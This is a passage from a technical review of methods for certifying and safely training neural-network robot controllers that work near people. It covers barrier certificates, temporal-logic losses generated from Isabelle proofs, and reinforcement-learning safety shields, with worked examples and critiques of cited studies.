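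After training, the engineers still need to find the largest region V(x) ≤ ρ that they can verify. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses bisection, raising ρ after each successful proof and lowering it after each failure. Before each proof attempt, a quick search looks for violations, so the verifier α,β-CROWN does not spend time on values of ρ that are plainly too large.

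Larger systems are becoming feasible with some certificates. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) reports training a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for a quadrotor with ten state variables, which took 644 seconds. The certificate proves contraction, meaning that any two runs inside the verified region draw closer together. This helps the quadrotor follow a planned path but does not by itself keep it away from obstacles. Some simulated runs left the verified region before the controller brought them back, and the proof does not cover their motion outside it.

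### A training loss that is itself the proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate check. At each training step, the method uses zonotopes to bound B over all the starting states and all the unsafe states. The states where B = 0 are harder to cover because they change whenever the weights change. The method splits the state space, discards every piece that provably contains no zero of B, and bounds dB/dt on the rest. The loss adds up the violations of all three conditions. If it reaches zero, training ends with a proof that the conditions hold at every state.

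The team trained only the barrier, for systems whose equations of motion were already fixed. To use the method on a robot, engineers would have to finish the controller first and include it in those equations.

The method succeeded on all 13 test problems, which had two to nine state variables, with each of ten random initialisations. Average times ran from 0.5 to 19 seconds on a laptop. The team compared it with FOSSIL, a tool that runs the counterexample loop, on a different and more powerful laptop. These are some of the results:

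| Problem | State variables | Barrier network | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 8 | one linear layer | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Ratschan | 9 | one linear layer | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% |
| Darboux | 2 | 8 hidden neurons | 5.2 s, 100% | 5.7 s, 90% |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 hidden neurons | 2.1 s, 100% | 0.5 s, 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | two hidden layers of 5 | 19.0 s, 100% | 0.1 s, 100% |

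FOSSIL was slower than set-based training on nine problems and faster on four, including the one where set-based training took longest. The results for high dimensions are also less impressive than they look, because every problem with four or more state variables used a single linear layer, which made the boundary between safe and unsafe states flat. The problems that needed a curved boundary had only two or three state variables. A robot arm beside a person would probably need both a curved boundary and many variables.

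The success rate also depended on settings that the team chose for each problem. On a Peruffo problem with four variables, a single linear layer always worked, but networks with hidden layers succeeded in only 30 to 90% of runs. The single layer never solved the Exponential problem within 10,000 training epochs. Splitting the state space can also require a lot of computation, since halving each of nine dimensions once gives 512 pieces. For most of the larger problems, the team split along only two dimensions.

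### Tracking controllers from backward reachable sets

A planned path can guide training towards safe states. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start from a path to a target and work backwards along it. For each time step, they compute a zonotope of states from which some permitted action leads into the next zonotope, despite disturbances. Any approximation must underestimate these sets, because every state in them needs a safe way forward, whereas a backward calculation from forbidden states must overestimate.

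The team then trained a network for each time step to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to pass three fixed obstacles. The car had three state variables (two for position and one for heading) and two inputs (speed and turning rate). Each network had four layers of 32 neurons, then a layer of three and an output layer of two. Training used 70 sampled states per time step and took seven to nine minutes for each of three planned paths. In 1,000 simulated runs per path, the car always avoided the obstacles and reached the target. On one path, the team also enlarged the starting set by 10, 20 and 30%, and the car succeeded in all 1,000 runs at each size.

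Every state in the backward sets has been proven to have a safe action, but the network has not been proven to choose it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their controller has no formal tracking guarantee. They considered reachability tools impractical for so many time steps, so they used conformal prediction, a statistical method. If a new run and the 1,000 test runs are independent and come from the same conditions, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the new run is the only failure is therefore at most one in 1,001, which gives the team's figure of 99.9%.

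This figure is an average over all possible test batches. For the particular controller tested, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The disturbances in the tests were also random, unlike a person who keeps stepping into the robot's way.

### When the person moves

Relative to the robot's base, the unsafe set is the space the person occupies, so it moves when the person walks. A boundary that separates the arm from the person now may run through the person a second later. In the braking example, a person approaching at w metres per second changes dB/dt to w − 0.25v. With w = 1.6, this is positive at every speed below 6.4 m/s, so the proof fails even with the stronger brakes.

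If the obstacle's path is known in advance, the barrier can depend on time as well as on the state, and dB/dt then includes the change in B caused by time alone. A person's path is not known. The engineers can instead make the person's position part of the state, treat the person's velocity as a disturbance, and require the motion condition to hold for every permitted velocity. For the braking arm, a barrier that works is

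B(d, v) = v²/8 + 0.4v + 0.1 − d.

The new term 0.4v is the distance a person covers at 1.6 m/s while the arm stops at the assumed 4 m/s². When the real brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², dB/dt is at most −0.25v − 0.4, however the person moves within the speed limit. The barrier has the same form as the separation distance S(v), which also allows for the robot's reaction time. However, the set of starting states has to shrink, and at a gap of 1 m the arm may now start at no more than about 1.5 m/s.

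The proof assumes that the person never approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, that the sensors measure the gap to within a known error (which the engineers add to the 0.1 m), and that contact with an arm at rest is safe. A person can walk up to the stationary arm and make B positive, so the arm may start again only once B is negative.

Li and colleagues give a related condition for Lyapunov functions. If V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step without disturbances, and a disturbance adds at most κρ to V, the system stays in the region V(x) ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, each disturbance may add up to 0.1 to V. This condition suits small disturbances such as wind. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), for example, the wind on a planar quadrotor with six state variables changes its acceleration by at most 0.003 m/s². A walking person changes the gap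 to the robot far more, so the controller has to correct for a much larger disturbance at each step.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all use test systems with fixed unsafe sets. Each person moving in a plane adds at least two state variables. Several people do not create conflicting demands on an arm that only brakes, because braking lowers the barrier for each of them at once. A mobile robot that steers around people may move closer to one person by moving away from another, and the verifier then has to show that some single action satisfies every barrier.

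## Turning rules about time into verified training losses

A barrier function keeps a robot out of a fixed set of states, but some rules depend on the order of events. The University of Edinburgh's example, "avoid this region until it is clear", forbids a position early in a run and permits it later. Engineers have to turn such a rule into a loss to train a network on it.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

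Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how states follow one another. A robot's planned path ends at some point, so Chevallier and colleagues use the version for finite traces, LTLf. A trace is a list of states at successive time steps, and each state is a list of measurements. The basic rules compare two measurements, and a few operators combine them:

- □p, *always*: p holds now and at every later step.
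- ◇p, *eventually*: p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, *until*: p holds at every step before q first holds.

For the example rule, let a be the robot's distance from the region in metres, negative if the robot is inside. Let c be the person's distance from the region minus the clearance the engineers require, so c is positive when the region is clear. The rule is then (a > 0) U (c > 0).

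If the region never clears, a robot that stays outside to the end satisfies a *weak* until but violates a *strong* one. The robot cannot make a person leave, so this rule needs the weak form, which Chevallier and colleagues use in LTLf. Under either form, the restriction ends once the region has been clear, so the robot may drive in even if a person has come back and is standing there. If that is unacceptable, engineers can instead write □(a > 0 or c > 0), which keeps the robot outside whenever the region is occupied.

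Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real time by giving its operators a time window in seconds, so □[0,50] p means that p holds for the next 50 seconds. Its "until" operator is strong, meaning that the second condition must eventually hold. Engineers who want the weak form have to add "or always a > 0", where a > 0 is the first condition.

### Robustness as nested minima and maxima

STL also has a graded version of truth called robustness. It is positive if a path obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size shows roughly how far the path is from the opposite verdict. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, give the standard definition. The robustness of "f > k" is f − k, and "not" changes the sign. "And" takes the minimum of two values and "always" takes the minimum over time, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. For the example rule this gives

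ρ = maxᵢ min(cᵢ, minⱼ≤ᵢ aⱼ).

At each sample i, the inner part takes the smaller of the person's clearance and the robot's smallest distance so far. The outer maximum then takes the largest of these values over the moments at which the region could count as clear.

| Sample | c | a, robot that waits | Inner value | a, robot that enters early | Inner value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
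| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Robustness | | | 0.2 | | −0.2 |

The early robot's value of −0.2 comes from the person's clearance at sample 2. A small change in the robot's path does not affect this value, so the gradient with respect to the path is zero and training cannot correct the mistake. Smoothed versions of the minimum and maximum depend on every input. With the smoothing described below at γ = 0.1, roughly 40% of the gradient reaches the robot's positions.

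### From Isabelle to PyTorch

Craig Innes and Ram Ramamoorthy had trained path-planning networks on LTL rules in 2020. According to Chevallier and colleagues, their code was incomplete and differed from the mathematics in their paper, which also left unclear how the operators behave where a trace ends. This motivated a first verified version, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), by Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot. It processed one number at a time. The current version works on tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that deep learning software uses, and runs the same experiments at least ten times faster. Its construction has six steps:

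1. *Represent the paths.* A tensor of size 5 × 2 × 4, for example, holds four paths with two coordinates at five time steps.
2. *Define truth.* A function Eval works through the rule and along the trace T, and returns true or false for each path. Isabelle/HOL checks expected facts about it, such as that "always always p" means the same as "always p".
3. *Define the loss.* A function L follows the same recursion but returns a number, with zero for true and a positive value for false. The comparison a ≤ b becomes the maximum of a − b and 0. Because a larger loss is worse, "and" becomes a maximum and "or" a minimum, the reverse of robustness.
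4. *Prove the loss sound and its derivative correct.* The derivative dL follows the chain rule through every operator. For "until" alone it is a long nested expression, in which a programmer could easily make a mistake.
5. *Generate the program.* Isabelle translates the definitions into OCaml, a programming language, through a thin layer of trusted rules.
6. *Connect it to training.* PyTorch calls L to compute the loss and dL to compute the gradient.

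The loss of "not p" cannot be calculated from the loss of p, because every satisfied comparison a ≤ b has a loss of zero. Chevallier and colleagues therefore rewrite negated rules, turning "not a ≤ b" into "b < a", and prove that the rewritten rule means the same as the original.

For a rule ρ, a trace T, a starting step t and a smoothing factor γ, the soundness theorem is

L(ρ, T, t, 0) ≥ 0, and

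L(ρ, T, t, γ) → 0 as γ → 0  ⇔  Eval(ρ, T, t) is true.

The first line means that the unsmoothed loss is never negative. The second amounts to the theorem from the first section, that this loss is zero exactly when the path obeys the rule. The theorem does not prove that a trained network obeys the rule.

The proof does not cover two other sources of error. An engineer still writes the function that turns the robot's positions into the measurements used in the rule, such as its distance from a point, and a wrong coordinate in that function changes the rule unnoticed. The theorem is about real numbers, but the generated code uses rounded ones.

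### A positive loss for an obeyed rule

The smoothed maximum is

max_γ(a, b) = γ ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)),

and the smoothed minimum is min_γ(a, b) = −max_γ(−a, −b). Both approach the exact functions as γ shrinks, but they have a derivative everywhere only while γ is positive. Chevallier and Fleuriot, in *A Verified Neurosymbolic Pipeline for Learning Linear Temporal Behaviour*, write the function out at γ = 0.1. If a path obeys two rules exactly, with a loss of zero for each, the loss for both together is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069. Over a longer path the excess grows. "Always" over 100 steps, with zero loss at each, gives 0.1 × ln 101, or about 0.46.

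Smoothing "or" causes the opposite error. If a path misses each of two alternatives by 0.05, the smoothed loss is 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019, even though the path breaks the rule. No threshold on the smoothed loss can therefore separate paths that follow the rule from paths that break it. Engineers should train with the smoothed loss and then evaluate the finished path with γ = 0.

A smaller γ reduces both errors but makes the computation less stable. Chevallier and colleagues tried values from 0.5 down to 0.001 on their most complicated task, and 0.005 was the lowest that gave stable results. They suggest lowering γ gradually during training, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as common practice in deep learning.

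### The path that jumped over the disk

In their simplest experiment, Chevallier and colleagues used gradient descent to move the points of a path directly, without a network. The path had 50 points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with both ends fixed, and had to stay out of a disk of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4). It started as an almost straight line with about seven points inside the disk.

When training used only the rule about staying outside the disk, the path still ran through it. Training moved the points until one lay before the disk and the next lay beyond it, so the path crossed the disk in a single time step. The loss was zero because no sample was inside. This wasn't caused by an error in the code or the proof, since "always" in LTLf means "at every sample", and the path satisfied that.

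Chevallier and colleagues then added a speed limit of 0.15 per step and an acceleration limit of 0.02 per step squared. The path now went round the disk in a wide, shallow arc.

These limits make a jump less likely but don't rule out every crossing. A step of 0.15 is too short to cross the middle of a disk 0.2 wide, but it can cut across the edge, passing up to 0.034 inside. The engineers can prevent this by enlarging the disk in the rule. If every sample is at least √(0.1² + 0.075²) = 0.125 from the centre and no step is longer than 0.15, every straight line between neighbouring samples stays outside the original disk. If the robot follows a curve between samples and its acceleration never exceeds 0.02, the bound on curved motion from the separation calculations increases the required radius to about 0.127.

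### Training a network on demonstrated movements

In its other experiments, the team trained a network that produces *dynamic movement primitives*. Such a primitive describes a movement as a damped spring that pulls towards a goal, plus a learned force that shapes the path. The network learns the parameters, and a simulation turns them into a path. Because the path changes smoothly with the parameters, the gradient of the rule's loss can pass back through the path to the network's weights.

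The network first spent 200 epochs learning to imitate a demonstrated curve of 100 points. The team then repeated the training for 500 epochs with the rule's loss added at equal weight:

| Rule | Imitation loss | Rule loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0587 | – |
| Always stay out of a disk of radius 0.1 | 0.0681 | 0.0263 |
| Eventually reach each of two points | 0.0694 | 0.0448 |
| Keep y at most 0.4 until x is at least 0.6 | 0.0688 | 0.0193 |
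| Avoid a disk, touch a point and keep y at most 0.8 | 0.0807 | 0.0284 |
| Reach one point, then another behind it | 0.0800 | 0.0486 |

Every rule made the imitation worse, as expected when the demonstration itself breaks the rule. The rule losses are hard to interpret because smoothing contributes to all of them. For the first disk, 100 steps that obeyed the rule perfectly at γ = 0.005 would give a loss of 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023, so smoothing accounts for most of the 0.0263. Producing the rest without a violation would require nearly all the points to lie on the disk's edge, so some points were probably slightly inside.

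In a further test, the path had to make two loops by visiting four points in order. The full rule nests four "eventually" operators, which requires up to 100 million evaluations for 100 steps. A looser rule requires each pair of points to be visited in order but does not fix the order of the pairs, and it needs at most 20,000 evaluations. When gradient descent moved the points of a path directly, only the full rule produced the double loop, and each iteration took over 70 times as long as with the looser rule. With movement primitives, the looser rule was enough, probably because the primitives tend to produce gentle curves. Using a looser rule is acceptable for the shape of a path but would be dangerous for safety, because the zero-loss theorem would then apply to a rule that permits the wrong order.

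### Real time and irregular samples

Robots do not always record their state at even intervals. A message may arrive late, or engineers may want more samples where the danger is greater. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) extends the pipeline to STL over signals sampled at any spacing. As the method moves from one sample to the next, it subtracts the gap between them from both ends of the time window. Suppose a rule requires a value to exceed 20 at some time between 5 and 10 seconds from now, and the samples are at 0, 2.3, 3.9, 7.7, 9.1 and 11.4 s. At 2.3 s the window is 2.7 to 7.7 s ahead, and at 3.9 s it is 1.1 to 6.1 s ahead. At 7.7 s it runs from −2.7 to 2.3 s, which includes the present, so the program checks the value there. In the paper's example the value first exceeds 20 at 11.4 s, after the window has closed, so the rule is false.

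Isabelle checked two theorems about GradSTL. The first is soundness: in the limit of no smoothing, the rule is true if the robustness is positive and false if it is negative. At exactly zero, it may be either. The second is that the derivative is correct for every positive γ. The soundness theorem covers only the sign of the robustness, so engineers should not read its size as a safety margin. GradSTL's recursion puts the start of the window into the same minima and maxima as the measurements, so the result can be a number of seconds where one would expect metres.

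In the case study, a medical robot in a single room has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, bring it to a patient in bed and return to its dock, waiting five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside. It must also obey a speed limit and keep clear of the desk, chair and bed. The initial path went straight from each place to the next, through some of the furniture. The team took 50 samples, more densely between the cabinet and the bed, where the path crossed the most obstacles. After 500 steps of optimisation, the plotted path went round the furniture and reached each place.

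This shows that the loss can guide a complicated plan, but it is weak evidence about safety near people. The optimiser adjusted the path directly, so the experiment did not test how a network handles new situations, and nobody walked through the room. The 50 samples over 50 seconds also average about one per second, and a person can walk 1.6 m in that time.

### Why no smooth logic has every desirable property

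Many teams use differentiable logics without a verified implementation. These are some of the differences:

| | Meaning of "and" | Rules about time | Verified training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | sum of losses | no | no |
| STLCG++ | exact or smoothed minimum of robustness | STL, even sampling | no |
| Edinburgh's LTLf loss | smoothed maximum of losses | LTLf, counted in steps | generated from proofs |
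| GradSTL | smoothed minimum of robustness | STL, any sampling | generated from proofs |

DL2, one of the first such logics for machine learning, adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or". STLCG++ evaluates all time steps at once instead of one after another, which makes it much faster on long signals. It can also adjust the time windows during training, for instance to learn how long a robot should wait. A team that uses it has to trust that the programmers wrote the code correctly.

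Proofs about a logic can uncover mistakes even when its training code is unverified. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) defined DL2 and several other logics in the proof assistant Rocq. They found and fixed errors in the published literature.

The choice of formula for "and" always involves a sacrifice. Engineers would like it to have three properties:

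- *Idempotence:* stating a rule twice has the same effect as stating it once.
- *Associativity:* the grouping of three rules does not matter.
- *Shadow-lifting:* an improvement in either rule always improves the total.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no formula has all three. A short argument shows why, if shadow-lifting means that the result A(x, y) strictly increases with both x and y. By associativity and idempotence,

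A(x, A(x, y)) = A(A(x, x), y) = A(x, y).

Since A strictly increases with its second input, equal results require equal second inputs, so A(x, y) = y. But then x has no effect, which contradicts shadow-lifting.

The logics lack different properties. The exact maximum lacks shadow-lifting: with losses of 0.5 and 0.3, slightly reducing the 0.3 does not change the result. DL2's sum lacks idempotence, so writing a rule twice doubles its loss. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their formula. The smoothed maximum also lacks idempotence, but writing a rule twice adds a fixed amount to its loss, γ ln 2, which is the 0.069 in the example above.

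In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the usual soundness theorems. They argue that a theorem about a loss of exactly zero has little practical use, because training never reaches exactly zero, and that it does not explain why a lower loss should mean better behaviour. They propose a logic in which a rule can be satisfied to a degree, and prove that the loss matches that degree. So far their result covers only rules that do not involve time. Engineers also still need a yes-or-no answer for a hard limit such as a protective distance.

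### Checking the network after training

A low loss is a poor predictor of what a verifier can prove. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small image classifiers with several logics, including their own, QLL, which uses the same smoothed maximum as the Edinburgh work. They then searched for violations near each test image with an attack that follows the gradient, and ran a verifier on a sample of the same images for up to 30 seconds each. These are average percentages of images over five training runs:

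| Rule | Logic | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not confuse clothing with footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Do not confuse clothing with footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Keep the correct digit | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Keep the correct digit | QLL | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

With the Gödel logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum, the attack failed on almost 95% of the images, but the verifier found violations for nearly all the images it checked. This is partly because the attack relies on the logic's own gradients, which vanish once a rule is satisfied. A logic that gives a poor training signal therefore also makes the attack a weaker test. QLL did best in these experiments, although the share of digit images for which the rule was proved varied widely between runs, and Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments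 purely demonstrative.

One recommended approach is to use the same formula for training and verification, and to retrain if verification fails. Vehicle, a specification language, supports this by compiling one specification into both a loss and a query for a verifier, so training and verification cannot end up using different specifications.

For a robot, the later check has to cover the closed loop. Engineers take the lowest possible value of each measurement from the reachable sets for each step and the time between steps, then put these values into the exact robustness formula. Minima and maxima never fall when their inputs rise, so the result is a lower bound on the robustness of every possible run. In the earlier example, suppose the robot's distance is at least 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.4 m at the four samples, and the person's clearance is at least −0.7, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 m. The robustness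 is then at least 0.1, which proves that all these runs satisfy the rule.

This calculation can fail even when the controller behaves correctly. Suppose the person may leave at either the third or the fourth sample. The lowest clearance at the third sample is then negative. The lowest robot distance at the fourth is also negative, because in some runs the robot has already entered. The formula combines these two values even though they come from different runs. Engineers can avoid this by checking each possible leaving time separately.

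They can also add one bit of memory to the state to record whether the region has been clear yet. The weak rule then forbids a fixed set of states, those where the robot is inside and the bit is still off. A barrier function can then prove that the rule holds for unlimited time. The temporal loss only has to bring the controller close enough for that proof to succeed.

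## Keeping the robot safe while it is still learning

The certificates and training methods described so far prove properties of a finished network. A controller that learns by trial and error on a real arm makes thousands of bad movements before training ends. In Thumm and Althoff's simulations, one training run had 6,000 episodes, so the collision rate of about 20% without a safeguard amounts to roughly 1,200 dangerous collisions. Verifying the network helps little at this stage, because each training update changes the weights and invalidates the last proof. Engineers can keep the learning phase in a simulator or put a shield between the network and the motors.

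### The shield as a procedure

In the method of Thumm and Althoff, the network chooses a new target posture every 200 ms, and a planner works out a path towards it. The shield runs every 4 ms:

1. *Propose:* take the next 4 ms of the planned movement.
2. *Append a stop:* plan a full braking movement from the end of that piece.
3. *Check:* compare the space the arm could fill during the piece and the stop with the human occupancy set for the same times.
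4. *Decide:* if they never overlap, carry out the piece and save its stop. Otherwise, carry out the last stop that passed.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It makes a new movement only if that movement comes with a stop that has been proved safe, so it always has such a stop to fall back on. The shield checks each movement while the arm is still carrying out the previous one, and a check takes 0.5 ms on average.

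The arm brakes along the path it was following, so it can resume the same movement once the person has moved away. Normal movements use joint accelerations of up to 2 rad/s², but the emergency stop may use 10 rad/s², because harder braking keeps the human occupancy set small.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites evidence that if a robot waits until it senses contact before stopping, it reacts too late to reduce the first impact much.

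### One control cycle

Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a person 0.80 m away, and the network's next command keeps the same speed. In 4 ms the gap can shrink by 2.6 × 0.004 m, or about 0.010 m, which leaves 0.790 m. Stopping from 1 m/s requires a separation of S(1) = 0.78 m, so the shield accepts the command and saves the stopping motion that goes with it.

If the person does approach at 1.6 m/s, the next cycle starts at 0.790 m. The network again proposes 1 m/s. The gap could now shrink to 0.779 m, which is less than 0.78 m, so the shield rejects the proposal and the arm carries out the saved stop. Before the arm comes to rest, it and the person together cover at most 0.68 m. This leaves 0.11 m, of which 0.10 m is the allowance for sensing and position errors.

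The check therefore enforces the stationary criterion, not the stricter rule that the gap must be at least S(v) at every moment.

Frequent checks let the arm work closer to people. If the shield checked each 200 ms action only once, it would have to allow for the gap shrinking by 0.52 m during the action. The arm could then move at 1 m/s only if the person was at least 1.30 m away.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

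A shield can do more than stop the robot when the network proposes an unsafe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into three groups. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, which can be a stop or a random choice among the safe actions. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Action masking* limits the network's choices to safe actions in advance.

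Suppose the arm is at rest, 0.8 m from a person, and can choose any speed from 0 to 1 m/s for the next 200 ms. A speed v is safe if the arm can complete the action and still stop in time:

0.8 − 0.2(1.6 + v) ≥ S(v)

This holds for speeds up to about 0.33 m/s. The table shows what the arm does with an unsafe and a safe proposal:

| Correction | Proposal of 0.9 m/s | Proposal of 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
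| Replace with a stop | 0 | 0.2 |
| Replace at random | anything from 0 to 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Project | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Mask by rescaling the range | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The choice of replacement action affects which actions the robot tries while it learns. Replacing an action with a stop makes the robot stand still more often than it would if it followed the network's output. Replacing it with a random safe action spreads the trials evenly over the safe range, which helps exploration but makes it harder for the robot to use what it has already learned.

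Projection concentrates the trials at the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the robot with almost none. Projection also requires solving an optimisation problem, often with a control barrier function as the constraint. Small rounding errors can make that problem unsolvable, so a projecting shield still needs a fallback.

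Masking preserves the pattern of exploration, but rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe. Masking is simple if the network chooses from a short list, because the program can remove the unsafe entries. For continuous actions, the program has to find a large part of the safe range at every step. The rescaling method that Krasowski and colleagues propose also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, a condition left out of the example above.

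One study compared the three approaches on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The unprotected controllers still broke the safety limits after their training had converged, while the protected ones never did. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. It was also the easiest method to implement for continuous actions.

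This ranking may not hold for a robot arm beside a person. Both test systems have few state variables, and the team could compute a fixed set of safe states in advance, which is impossible when a person walks about. Of the 47 studies in their survey, only three involved robot arms, and none of those used masking. *X-Safe* (2026) has since applied masking to robot arms, but its guarantee is probabilistic and covers quasi-static environments, in which the surroundings hardly move, so it does not cover a person reaching across the bench.

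### What the network learns from a corrected action

Training stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After a correction there are two actions to choose from, the one the network proposed and the one the robot carried out. Suppose the network proposed 0.9 m/s and projection reduced this to 0.33 m/s. The program can store

- 0.9 m/s with the reward that the robot actually earned;
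- 0.9 m/s with that reward minus a penalty for the intervention;
- 0.33 m/s with the reward that the robot earned; or
- two records, one for each of the last two options.

The first option can make a controller depend on its shield. Under projection, every proposal between 0.33 and 1 m/s leads to the same movement and the same reward, so the network gets no training signal to propose a lower speed. It may therefore propose 0.9 m/s at this distance even after training. Removing the shield because the trained robot has never hit anyone would be a serious mistake.

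Thumm and Althoff stored the network's own action and did not penalise interventions directly. But a stop still lowers the total reward, because each extra step subtracts a point. This indirect penalty probably helped the controller learn to go around the person.

Storing the executed action keeps the record accurate, but it trains the network on an action the network did not output. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from such data, but *on-policy* algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the data come from the current controller. In the quadrotor tests, storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement usually changes the action more.

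For both replacement and projection, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The protected controllers also outperformed the average unprotected one. A constant penalty was enough in these tests.

In other tasks, the size of the penalty is hard to get right. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several values on a simulated robot that had to reach the correct button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the controller learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of the task, and its task performance dropped sharply. The two studies' results probably differ because of their tasks. A quadrotor earns a high reward by hovering at its target, where it is also far from its limits, whereas a robot among moving obstacles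 often has to pass close to an obstacle to reach its goal.

### Reducing the number of interventions

Even when an intervention is harmless, sudden braking strains the joints and can be uncomfortable for people nearby, and the robot loses time getting back up to speed. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff therefore added a second check before each action begins, to test whether the robot could complete the whole action and then stop, like the 200 ms check in the example above. If the test fails, the program looks for a better action instead of waiting for the shield to interrupt.

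Two methods were tried for finding a safe action. *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes the safety check. *Proactive projection* shortens the movement to end in free space, or moves the robot to the nearest free point if it is already too close to an obstacle. If neither finds a safe action, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. The original shield keeps running underneath, so a mistake in this extra step can cause an unnecessary stop but not a dangerous collision.

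The team tested both methods on a simulated six-jointed arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the shield intervened in 2.5% of the network's actions, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both methods reduced the 2.5% rate to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to about one in an episode of 400 actions. Replacement did not lower the reward, and projection lowered it only slightly.

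They also tried constrained reinforcement learning, which adjusts the penalty automatically to keep interventions below a chosen limit. On the arm, it failed to produce a controller that did the task well and triggered few interventions, even after extensive tuning. In the mobile robot tasks, proactive replacement often failed to find a safe action by drawing at random.

The team then ran the controllers on a real Schunk arm. The shielded controller completed the task consistently, and the extra check produced smoother movements and fewer interventions, because the arm could move away from the person before it had to stop. The team gives no counts for these trials, so the evidence for the tenfold reduction comes from the simulation.

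### How well shielded robots learn their tasks

A shield may slow learning because it prevents the robot from trying many actions. In Thumm and Althoff's test with random targets, the unprotected controller learned slightly faster, but both controllers ended with a success rate of about 65%. Apart from the episodes in which the person walked into the stationary arm, the shielded controller's failures were timeouts, which made up about 25% of all episodes. Thumm and Althoff found that the person was blocking the way to most of the targets in these timeouts, so no safe controller could have reached those targets in time.

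In the harder test, where the person stood on the shortest path, the shield improved learning. The shielded controller learned to go around the person. The unprotected controller collided in almost every episode during the first half of training. Each collision ended the episode, so the controller gained little experience of what lay beyond the person and never learned to reach the target.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) is a benchmark for testing a wider range of work. In its eight simulated tasks, recorded human movements control the simulated person. When the person has to wait for the robot, for example during a handover, the recording plays slowly back and forth instead of freezing. The shield stops the arm before contact or, for handovers, slows it to 5 mm/s.

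They trained controllers for six of the tasks on a simulated Schunk arm, with five random seeds each:

| Task | Shield's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | stop before contact | solved |
| Pick up and place an object | stop before contact | solved |
| Lift an object together with a person | stop before contact | partly solved |
| Hand an object to a person | slow to 5 mm/s | partly solved |
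| Take an object from a person | slow to 5 mm/s | not solved |
| Stack objects together with a person | stop before contact | not solved |

In the pick-and-place task, the best controller succeeded nearly 100% of the time and outperformed the hand-written program used as its example. The controller earned extra reward for choosing actions similar to that program's, so this method requires an expert program that is available throughout training.

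Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. The shield ran in every experiment, so the results cannot show how much it contributed to the failures. They report success rates and rewards but not how often the shield intervened, which would have helped to estimate its contribution.

They also tested whether controllers memorise the recorded movements. For the lifting task, they trained on seven of the nine recordings and tested on the other two, and repeated this with five different splits. Performance on the unseen recordings was only slightly lower. Nine recordings cover a small part of what people do, which limits the evidence about task performance but not the shield's proof, because the proof covers any movement within the assumed speed limit.

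### Whether a shield makes verifying the network unnecessary

The argument for relying on a shield has two premises. Only movements the robot carries out can hurt someone, and the shield allows a movement only if there is a proof that the robot can stop. If both are true, no fault in the network can cause a dangerous collision, so the network does not need to be verified for safety.

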